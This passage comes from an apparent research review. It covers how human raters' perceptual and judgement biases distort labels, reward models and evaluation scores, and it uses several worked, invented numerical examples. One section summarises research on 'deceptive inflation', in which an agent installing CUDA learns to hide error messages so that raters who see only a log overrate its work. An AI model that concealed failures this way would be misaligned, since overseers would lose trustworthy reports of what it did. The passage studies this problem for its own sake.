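These experiments show that people approve more of answers they agree with, which is an effect on how they judge answers or what they report. The evidence that agreement also changes how they read comes mainly from the experiments with political chatbots. None of the experiments tracked what people looked at or planted the same error in agreeable and disagreeable answers, so we don't know whether raters miss more errors in answers they agree with. The laboratory work on motivated perception makes it plausible that they would stop checking those answers sooner.

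These results are also hard to apply to preference data. In the experiments, the AI agreed with participants who were the users or imagined that they were, but paid raters usually judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous and the model agrees, a rater who thinks otherwise has good reason to mark the answer down. Sycophancy towards the user should raise ratings most when the rater shares the user's opinion or is the user, as on Arena.

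### Suggestions shown before the rater judges

To save time, many labelling projects have an AI system propose a label and ask people to accept or correct it, a practice called pre-annotation. The suggestion could affect the rater at any stage, by directing them to one part of the material, giving them a reading to confirm, or simply making one label easier to give than another.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A value for one year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", appeared above each table, and the worker marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves to control the errors, and they took their reference labels from an earlier two-step check by experts. The results cover the last seven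 tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

Workers judged about two thirds of these suggestions correctly. How often they caught an error depended on its type:

| What was wrong with the suggested value | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped or invented number | 82% | 18% |
| A number from the wrong year or category in the same table | about 77% | about 23% |
| A number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% | 69% |

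Workers missed significantly more errors when the suggested number appeared elsewhere in the table. They may have searched for the number and stopped when they found it, without checking the row and column headings. That would be a failure of sampling caused by the suggestion. But someone working without a suggestion could also easily copy the wrong cell. The experiment had no group without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues say they were unable to include, so we don't know how many more errors workers missed because of the suggestions.

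The rule-based errors seem to come more from a lack of knowledge than from trust in the AI. Workers had the rules on every screen, but applying them took some understanding of emissions accounting. On one table, from BlackBerry, the AI's suggestion was right but hard to verify without specialist knowledge, and 79% of workers rejected it. If they had been deferring to the AI, they would have accepted it.

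At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics flagged more suggestions, including more correct ones. Workers who had not taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed like those with a favourable view.

Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detected errors more reliably. Sceptics flagged more of the wrong suggestions but also more of the right ones, so part of the difference was in how readily they flagged anything (their criterion, in signal detection terms). Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so flagging more of everything would raise accuracy. Sceptics who flagged ten percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions would score about 1.4 points higher without being any better at telling the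 two apart. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the same habit would lower their accuracy by eight points. The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the results.

In one of three other randomised parts of the experiment, half the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They accepted more wrong suggestions and rejected fewer right ones than the other workers did. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a statistical model with further controls. The shift towards accepting suggestions was probably mostly a response bias, since the extra typing gave workers a reason to press "correct" even when they had doubts. The typing may also have discouraged them from looking for errors that they would have to fix.

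The researchers also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, expecting this to give workers a lasting impression of the AI. It made no meaningful difference to how workers did on the other seven tables. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and others, which found that people relied on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may have been too few to create a lasting impression, or workers may have judged each suggestion on its own.

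Half the workers could earn a bonus of 75 pence, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%. This did not improve accuracy either, which suggests that workers believed the wrong values rather than noticing the errors and leaving them uncorrected. But the incentive was weak, worth an average of 7.5 pence per eligible worker.

Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, so the errors did not come mainly from rushing individual judgments. More time across the whole task was associated with higher accuracy in the statistical model, though the simple correlation between the two was close to zero.

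Pre-annotation is a particular danger for projects that check quality by measuring agreement, because five raters who see the same wrong suggestion can all accept it and agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues cite Fort and Sagot, who found that errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it. NVIDIA's raters could not consult an AI model, which removes one way they might all have seen the same suggestion.

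### The items that came before

Raters work through long batches, and their idea of what counts as a bad answer may depend on the answers they have already seen. The best-known demonstration is *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), in which people saw a long series of dots in shades from purple to blue and said whether each one was blue. Some participants saw fewer and fewer blue dots, and they began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple.

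The same thing happened with more complicated material. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to call neutral faces threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject innocuous ones. This widening of a category as its clear examples become rare is called prevalence-induced concept change. It occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it or instructed and paid them to resist it.

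A person who starts calling a purple dot blue may be seeing it differently or may have changed their idea of what counts as blue. Either could produce the same criterion shift in a signal detection analysis. Levari (2022), in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*, offers an explanation that requires no change in how the dots look. According to range-frequency theory, people judge an item partly by its rank among the others they have seen. A purplish dot ranks low among many blue ones, but once those are gone, it is one of the bluest left.

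Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* and found that feedback could reverse it. As blue dots became rare, people who received no feedback called more ambiguous dots blue, while people who learned after each dot whether they had been right called fewer of them blue. The second pattern resembles visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. Because the same kinds of dots produced both patterns, the cause is probably judgement or report rather than the eye adapting to the colours, at least for dots.

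Raters who label harmful answers could face the same conditions, because the share of harmful answers falls as a model becomes safer. Suppose that of 1,000 answers from an early model, 400 are harmful, 200 are borderline but allowed by the guidelines, and 400 are plainly harmless. Raters flag 95% of the harmful answers, 20% of the borderline ones and none of the rest. Of 1,000 answers from a later model, 40 are harmful, still 200 are borderline, and 760 are harmless. The table gives invented results for three ways raters might respond to this change.

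| Model and raters' standard | Harmful answers flagged | Borderline answers flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 380 of 400 | 40 of 200 | 420 | 90% |
| Later model, same standard | 38 of 40 | 40 of 200 | 78 | 49% |
| Later model, wider standard | 38 of 40 | 120 of 200 | 158 | 24% |
| Later model, narrower standard | 32 of 40 | 10 of 200 | 42 | 76% |

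The number of harmful answers has fallen by 90%. If raters keep the same standard, flags fall by 81%, because borderline answers now account for about half of them. If the standard widens, flags fall by only 62%, and three quarters of them are on answers that the guidelines allow. The later model then looks about twice as harmful as it would under the old standard. In the last row the standard narrows, which might happen if raters received regular feedback. Flags fall by 90%, which happens to match the real improvement, but raters now miss 8 of the 40 harmful answers instead of 2.

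It is uncertain whether harm labels drift like this. Participants in the dot experiments judged very simple items in quick succession, whereas raters have written guidelines and more time for each answer. A model also improves over months, during which the raters may change. But new raters would not necessarily restore the old standard. If people judge an answer by its rank among those they have seen, someone who starts with the safer model will learn a wider idea of harm from the first day.

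Comparisons between two answers should be less vulnerable to drift in a rater's standard, because a stricter standard, like a bad mood, applies to both answers. The drift affects labels given to one answer at a time, such as "harmful" or "acceptable", because the rater needs a fixed standard to judge each answer against.

The previous item can also affect a rating. In a contrast effect, a mediocre answer may seem good after a terrible one. In assimilation, a rater's score stays close to the one they have just given. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence effects in crowdsourced annotations*, tested whether each label in three existing datasets was related to the one before it. They found clear evidence of sequence effects and note that these can push a score in either direction.

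Such correlations don't show at which stage of rating the effect occurs. A mediocre answer might seem better to a rater after a terrible one, or the rater might see it the same way but use the scale differently. A rater who has flagged four answers in a row might also feel that an acceptable one is due, and so lean towards that label before reading the next answer.

Order also matters over a whole session. Beck and colleagues cite their earlier study, *Order effects in annotation tasks* (2024), which found that annotators' judgements depended on when an item appeared. Fatigue, practice and comparison with earlier items could all contribute. They could not test for order effects in the emissions experiment because the software shuffled the tables for each worker but did not record their order.

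## Labels for images, faces and speech

Labeling photographs or recordings is a perceptual task in the ordinary sense, because raters look at a smile or listen to a voice. Images and recordings are also easier to measure than prose, since software can estimate how far the corners of a mouth have risen, and a researcher can play the same recording to two groups of people. Several studies have found large distortions in these labels, but few can show whether raters saw or heard something different or only answered differently.

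### Happy women and angry men

Programs that recognise facial expressions learn from photographs that people have labelled "happy", "angry" and so on. Developers generally assume that the annotators' mistakes are random. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Chen and Joo (2021) tested this assumption by checking whether annotators give men and women the same label for the same expression.

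Chen and Joo defined an expression by its action units, a standard set of codes for facial muscle movements. A happy face combines raised cheeks with lip corners pulled up. They used a program called OpenFace to detect these movements in existing datasets. The table shows the percentage of men and of women labeled "happy" when OpenFace detected the same movements.

| Dataset | Cheeks and lip corners: men / women | Lip corners only: men / women |
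|---|---|---|
| ExpW (web photographs) | 80.1 / 87.0 | 66.3 / 77.0 |
| RAF-DB (web photographs) | 80.8 / 90.5 | 82.2 / 86.8 |
| AffectNet, labelled by hand (web photographs) | 77.8 / 86.0 | 60.8 / 72.5 |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory photographs) | 88.4 / 89.0 | 38.3 / 48.7 |

All the differences in the web datasets are statistically significant, but neither difference in the Chicago database is. Chen and Joo think laboratory datasets avoid the bias because experts vet them. But the Chicago gap for lip corners alone is as wide as the one in ExpW, and the database, with only 1,207 photographs, may be too small for a bias to reach statistical significance.

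The comparison also depends on OpenFace, which was wrong about lip corners on roughly 11% of faces when Chen and Joo checked it against expert coding. They conclude that its errors can't have caused the gap because it was equally accurate for men and women, but the errors could still contribute if women smile more often in the photographs. Suppose that 45% of women and 35% of men really smile, and that OpenFace is right 88% of the time for both. Of the faces it marks as smiling, 86% of the women and 80% of the men really are, so fair annotators would still call a larger share of those women happy. The published accuracy scores imply a similar difference in the photographs used for the check, where OpenFace correctly found raised lip corners on about 37% of women and 28% of men. Its errors could therefore explain a good part of the gap.

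Annotators labelled men angry more often than women. Among RAF-DB faces with a lowered brow, 29.5% of men and 6.1% of women were labelled angry. The gap is too large for software error alone to explain, but the comparison is rougher because anger involves four facial movements and Chen and Joo matched faces on only one at a time. The men may have shown more of the other three.

A model trained on the ExpW labels reproduced the bias. Chen and Joo tested it on Chicago photographs chosen so that 36.3% of the men and 36.3% of the women were happy. The model called 33.4% of the men and 39.2% of the women happy. Chen and Joo then changed some ExpW labels until "happy" was equally common among men and women with the same movements. A model trained on the new labels called 36.0% of the men and 36.6% of the women happy. However, the new labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the second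 model's training set also had equal numbers of men and women for each combination of movements, and the first model's apparently did not.

AffectNet is a second example. Its creators had people label about half of the photographs, trained a network on those labels, and used it to label the rest. The automatic labels show a similar gap between men and women.

Chen and Joo believe that annotators perceive a face as a whole, so its gender influences how they read the expression. In that case, a woman's smile would actually look happier to them than the same smile on a man. But an annotator might also see the same ambiguous half-smile on both faces and guess "happy" for the woman, and nothing in the datasets distinguishes between these two explanations.

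### Friendly and unfriendly masks

Mulder, Prummer and colleagues (2023), in *Drift–diffusion modeling reveals that masked faces are preconceived as unfriendly*, used the drift diffusion model to try to separate two reasons a surgical mask might make a face seem unfriendly. The mask might hide the smile, which changes the evidence, or people might already associate masks with something threatening. The researchers blended a happy face and an angry one in different proportions and made a masked copy of each blend. They analysed data from 136 people, who each judged 608 faces as friendly or unfriendly as quickly as they could.

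Masks made facial expressions harder to tell apart. Contrary to expectation, people also called masked faces friendly slightly more often than they should have. But they took longer to judge clearly happy masked faces than clearly angry ones, which suggests the opposite bias.

In the fitted model, two opposite biases account for this. Masks moved the starting point towards "unfriendly", which Mulder and colleagues interpret as a preconception about masks, and moved the drift bias towards "friendly", which they interpret as perceptual. They suggest that the outline of a mask may look a little like a smile. Alternatively, the mouths in the blends may have looked slightly too angry, and the mask hid them. The drift rate also depended about a third less on the expression, as expected with half the face hidden.

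It is uncertain whether both biases exist. By one common measure of fit, the version of the model with both biases was the best on average and fitted 32% of participants best. By a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily, it was best for only 5%, and a version with neither bias was best for 54%.

The starting-point result is also odd. Masked and unmasked faces came in random order, so a mask could not have made anyone lean towards "unfriendly" before the picture appeared. People would have had to notice the mask and then shift their starting point before weighing up the expression. They may have done so, since a mask is easy to spot, but then the bias would not be purely a prior expectation, because it would depend on seeing the mask.

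### The same voice in two listening tests

Developers of synthetic voices usually measure quality with listener ratings. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, describes the standard method, in which listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is called the mean opinion score, or MOS. In a comparison version, listeners hear two recordings and rate how much more natural one sounds than the other.

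Listeners tend to use the whole scale even when every recording in a test is good or every one is bad, a habit called range-equalizing bias. The table below gives invented scores for six voices in two tests. Each score is the average of two others. The first comes from a fixed scale, on which a quality of 0 scores 1 and a quality of 100 scores 5. The second comes from a scale stretched to fit the test, so the worst voice in the test scores 1 and the best scores 5.

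| Voice | True quality | Score in first test | Score in second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.4 | not included |
| B | 45 | 2.6 | not included |
| C | 70 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| D | 80 | not included | 3.4 |
| E | 90 | not included | 4.4 |
| F | 95 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Voice C's score falls by 1.3 points although the voice is unchanged. Anyone who compared scores across the two tests would also conclude that B sounds better than C.

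Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, found a drop of about this size with real voices. Listeners in an earlier test had rated 187 systems, including some recordings of natural speech. Cooper and Yamagishi recruited 200 new listeners for four smaller tests, limited to the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those systems.

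In the original test, no recording from the top 11 systems received a 1. When people heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, even though five of the 11 were real human speech. The lowest-ranked system's average score fell by 1.28 points, whereas the largest rise in any of the new tests was 0.15. Each average came from more than 300 ratings, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large. The new listeners probably weren't just harsher in general, because the best voices' scores should then have fallen too.

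Listeners only partly adjusted their use of the scale to the samples they heard. Even in the smallest test, they gave high scores more often than low ones, so they must have kept some idea of how good a synthetic voice can be.

The effect may have distorted published scores. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those tests differed in many ways, including their listeners and sentences, but better competing systems would have lowered the score even if nothing else had changed.

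Range-equalizing bias is probably a bias in judgement or report, because listeners could produce it just by applying the labels differently to the same recording, much as the range-frequency explanation of the dot experiments assumes. But perception may also play a part. Among the top 11 systems, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest test, and this may be because people who hear only good voices begin to notice small flaws. The scale could also explain the result, since listeners who have to fit 187 systems onto five points will give most of the best ones a 4 or a 5, which hides the differences between them.

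Audio researchers try to keep listeners' scoring consistent by including anchors, which are deliberately degraded recordings, in every test. In the widely used MUSHRA test, listeners compare several versions of a recording with a clean reference and score each from 0 to 100. Cooper and Yamagishi describe earlier experiments in which MUSHRA scores still changed when the anchors stayed the same but the other recordings were different. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024) also lists range-equalizing bias, the tendency to spread scores across the whole scale, among the biases that affect MUSHRA. It favours asking listeners which of two samples is better, because this doesn't require a rating scale.

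*MUSHRA-1S* (2025) reports that three listening tests ranked three versions of a speech codec, which compresses speech for transmission, in the same order. The tests were ordinary MUSHRA, a MUSHRA variant that presents one system at a time, and plain ratings. Scores from the two MUSHRA tests differed by at most 3.4 points out of 100. The paper suggests that listeners used the scale consistently because they had heard the range of qualities during training. But all three tests covered the same wide range, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores would stay the same with a narrower one.

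Listeners can also avoid the two ends of the scale. *ODAQ* (2024), a dataset of audio ratings, reports this tendency, called contraction bias. Listeners trained to identify audio faults can have trouble with the scale too. In *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025), one group had this training but little or no experience of MUSHRA tests, and they scored a middling anchor so low that it ended up close to a much worse one. They could presumably hear the difference between the anchors, but they didn't use the numbers as experienced listeners did.

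### Telling AI-made images from photographs

Researchers can calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) directly when people judge whether an image is a photograph or AI-made, because each judgment has a right answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) calculates both for 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session, and judged another 40. The trainer showed 50 AI-made images and seven real ones, and pointed out faults such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, objects that could not work, and inconsistent shadows.

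After training, d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved slightly towards answering "AI" (−0.12), but not significantly (p = 0.230). The analysts had become better at telling the two kinds of image apart, not merely more suspicious. This matters because, according to Kamali and colleagues, earlier training on AI-made faces had often made people reject more real photographs. With 32 analysts, though, the data are also consistent with a criterion shift of about −0.3.

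Kamali and colleagues also report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, but these figures reflect the difference in difficulty between two image sets, not the effect of training. One group saw set A before training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The reported figures are the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy. Since both groups had the training, its effect cancels out. Comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same set gives a better estimate of the effect of training. The table shows the rounded accuracies implied by the published regression.

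| Images | Set A: untrained → trained | Set B: untrained → trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI-made | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

Most of the gain therefore came from AI-made images, the reverse of what Kamali and colleagues conclude. The averages in the table do agree with the signal detection result. They imply a rise in d′ of about 0.39 and a change in c of about −0.11. Some of the improvement could still be due to practice, because no group judged the second set without training.

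Analysts may have improved because they looked in better places, or because they recognised faults they had previously seen but ignored. Their written comments are weak evidence for both explanations. After training, they mentioned anatomy less often and implausible objects more often, but only 11 analysts commented both before and after, and both changes could have been due to chance.

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same measures to compare people with AI models. Nineteen models judged 198 portraits. The human results came from an earlier study, not yet peer reviewed, in which 1,667 adults each judged 20 portraits from the same collection, half of them real.

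| Who judged the portraits | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| Adults in their 60s | 65.9% | 0.87 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |

Older adults were worse at telling real portraits from AI-made ones, but as a group they did not favour either answer. Age itself may not be the cause. Only 79 participants were in their sixties, most of the sample used phones, and nobody could zoom in.

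Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity but was no more accurate than adults in their twenties, because it labeled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made as well as every portrait that was. This low threshold for labeling a portrait AI-made would produce more errors if AI-made images were rare. At the rates in the experiment, if 50 of 1,000 portraits were AI-made, Fable 5 would flag all 50 along with about 216 real photographs. Sol would flag about 44 of the 50 and about 14 real photographs.

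Kim and colleagues conclude that the leading models are better than people at telling real from AI-made, but less balanced between the two answers. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because each model is scored individually while the human figures are averages over many people. If half of an age group called nearly everything real and the other half called nearly everything AI-made, the group's average c would still be about zero.

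The adults also ticked which visual cues they had used. After adjustment for age, sex and device, only skin or fabric texture was associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points. People who ticked the eyes did worse than those who didn't. Where people look may therefore explain some of the differences in sensitivity, although they filled in the checklist afterwards and nobody recorded where they looked.

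## How distorted readings enter reward models and evaluation scores

A reward model learns from raters' choices through a formula that links scores to the odds that raters will prefer one answer to another. If a confident tone leads most raters to choose an answer with a wrong date, training pushes the model to score that answer above the alternative.

### A bias that raters share

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

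P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Raters in this model sometimes pick the worse answer, but only at random. Suppose instead that they all share a bias:

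perceived quality = *q* + λ × *f*

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, *f* is 1 if the answer has a confounding feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is how much the feature adds to the quality that raters perceive. Suppose answer A is confident but worse than B by 0.5, and λ is 1. Unbiased raters would choose A 38% of the time. With the bias, the perceived gap is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 in A's favour, so raters choose A 62% of the time.

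As with the missed dates earlier, a majority vote makes this worse. If raters otherwise choose independently, the majority picks A 72% of the time with 5 raters, 90% with 25, and about 99% with 101.

With enough data, the reward model reproduces the error exactly. It scores A 0.5 points higher than B, although A is 0.5 points worse, because a 0.5-point lead corresponds to the 62% preference for A in the labels. It also adds a point for confident tone to answers that no rater has seen. The language model can then earn a higher reward by improving its answers or by sounding more sure of them.

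The bias cancels out if both answers are confident, and it changes which answer most raters choose only if the gap in quality is smaller than λ. If A were worse than B by 2, it would still lose, but with 27% of the votes instead of 12%.

Some biases, such as position bias, are easier to remove. Suppose that raters add a point to whichever answer is on the left, and that tone has no effect. They choose A 62% of the time when it is on the left and 18% of the time when it is on the right. If the developer randomises the order, A gets 40% of the votes overall, close to the unbiased 38%. With the order randomised, position bias makes the two answers look slightly more alike, but it can't make the worse one win. Randomising works because position is independent of the answer. It doesn't remove a bias towards a confident tone, because the tone is part of the answer wherever it appears on the screen.

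### Win rates

The same calculation applies when people compare finished systems. Suppose two language models write equally good answers, but model X sounds confident in 60% of them and model Y in 20%. If the models' tones vary independently, X alone sounds confident in 48% of comparisons and Y alone in 8%. With λ = 1, X wins 59% of the time. A test with 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so X would appear clearly better. Even if all of X's answers were worse by 0.2, X would still win 55% of the time.

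Evaluators can also repeat a mistake that raters made during training. If one group of raters has taught a model to sound confident, a second group with the same bias will conclude that training improved the model. This is one way training can lead evaluators to approve more wrong outputs, which Wen and colleagues observed.

Automatic evaluations have the same problem. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ranked eight language models with an ordinary reward model and then with one they had trained to ignore bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, while Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. The change shows that formatting affected the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the second ranking was right, since the researchers had no independent measure of the models' quality.

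### Why choices alone can't reveal a bias

In the example, a developer cannot work out λ from the choices alone and subtract it, because the choices show only that A seems better by 0.5. A could actually be worse by 0.5 with a bonus of 1 for tone, better by 0.5 with no bonus, or better by 1.5 with a penalty of 1. All three predict that 62% of raters will choose A.

An experimenter could write the same answer in a confident and a neutral tone and measure how much the tone changes raters' choices. The experimenter would still have to decide whether that change was an error, because some raters may simply want confident answers.

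Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

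They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants fits every reward function, so the behaviour rules none of them out. This remains true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with such problems by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and give three very simple ones that always fit:

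- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails every time.

Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions, while a believable account of a human being needs much more. For instance, people will pay a different amount for something when they have just thought of an unrelated number, and a full account would have to say why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. We also can't use simplicity to tell an explanation from its exact opposite. A person who wants accurate answers and usually recognises them behaves just like someone who wants inaccurate answers and usually mistakes accurate ones for inaccurate ones, and the two descriptions are about equally long.

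The theorem about behaviour is certain, but other parts of this argument are less secure. The claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language for writing the descriptions.

They conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

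Ordinary reward modelling makes the strong assumption that every consistent pattern in raters' choices reflects something they want and only the inconsistent remainder is error. A bias that raters share therefore counts as a preference by definition. A test with planted errors instead assumes that raters would want to reject an answer if they knew its date was wrong. This assumption is easy to accept, but it comes from the experimenter rather than from the data.

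### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines the behavior that training rewards when raters can't see everything an AI system did. For example, an AI agent installing software might run hundreds of commands, while the rater sees only a log.

Let *s* be what the agent really did and *o* what the rater saw. The rater's belief function, B(*s* | *o*), gives the probability that the rater assigns to each possible course of events after seeing *o*. If G(*s*) is the true value of what happened, the rater judges the log by its expected value:

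G_obs = the sum of B(*s* | *o*) × G(*s*) over every possible *s*

Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited data learns G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The agent therefore learns to do whatever looks best in the log.

Their main example is an agent that has installed the drivers for a graphics card and must decide whether to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can stop there, install CUDA normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. Stopping is worth 1, a successful installation 11, and a failure that appears in the log −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, one less than a visible failure, because the user would want to know about it.

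If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. Suppose that the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The log then seems worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2. That is much better than the −4 for a visible failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's three options have these average values:

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
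|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The honest installation is the best option, but training rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores higher by making raters overestimate its work. Suspicion gives little protection, because with these values hiding errors is still rewarded unless the rater thinks a log like this conceals a failure more than 83% of the time. The general threshold is 5 / (5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra harm of hiding the failure. If hiding does no extra harm, the threshold is 100%, so the rater would have to be certain that the log conceals a failure.

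Too much suspicion can cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and a sceptical rater doubts that the agent did the work. The agent learns to print a long log to prove that it did, though the rater would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that whenever partial views lead RLHF to prefer a suboptimal policy over every optimal one, the result involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

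Knowing exactly what raters believe would help only in some cases. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of simulated raters and gave the reward-learning program those raters' belief functions. The agents then found the best option in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The method can fail because some courses of events look identical to raters. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, so the program can infer only the average value of the two from the raters' choices. A reward function that greatly overvalues the hidden version can therefore fit the data as well as the correct one.

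In these examples, raters read the log correctly but lack information that nobody showed them. The theory allows any belief function, so it can also describe a rater who stops reading halfway through an answer. If she assumes that the rest is as good as the beginning, training will reward answers that start well, even if they end with a wrong date. The theory can also describe a rater who reads the date and believes it because the answer sounds confident. The fit isn't exact, because the theorem assumes that all raters see the same thing, while two raters may skip different parts of an answer.

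### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

One safeguard would be to show raters their choices again and ask them to explain or correct them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether people would notice if they were shown a choice they had not made. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness". In the original choice-blindness experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces and did not notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

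Wu asked 50 people on the recruitment site Prolific to compare 20 pairs of answers each. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences from the AI company Anthropic. After some choices, Wu showed the rater one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected.

Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91% (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Of the 50 raters, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which correctly mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the rater praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

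Of the 182 justifications that didn't mention the swap, 42 described the answer on the page, 69 described the answer the rater had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. The raters who wrote those 69 probably relied on memory and may not have reread the page. Some raters may also have noticed something odd and said nothing. Nine who reported no swap during the task described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Raters therefore did not report 91% of the swaps, but the share they failed to notice may be smaller.

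Choice blindness concerns memory and self-report more than perception. To notice the swap, raters had to remember which answer they had chosen and recognise that the page showed a different one. They could have failed to do this without misreading either answer when they chose. The experiment shows that developers can't rely on raters to catch recording errors. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because an ordinary platform would have saved the rater's actual choice before the swap.

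Wu also tested 15 language models that could serve as judges in place of people. Each model chose one answer from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models had an easier task than the people, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every false claim.

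When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error mixed the two tests for the others. If a model can identify its own choice but changes it on request, its bias is at least partly a response bias. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

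### Random errors and consistent ones

Wu's last experiment tested how reward models respond to wrong labels. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data. DeBERTa has 86 million parameters, and Gemma has about 2 billion.

Wu measured the margin, which is the average gap between a reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers in a separate test set. Swapping an estimated 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma halved the margin. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell much less. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the 0.9-point drop.

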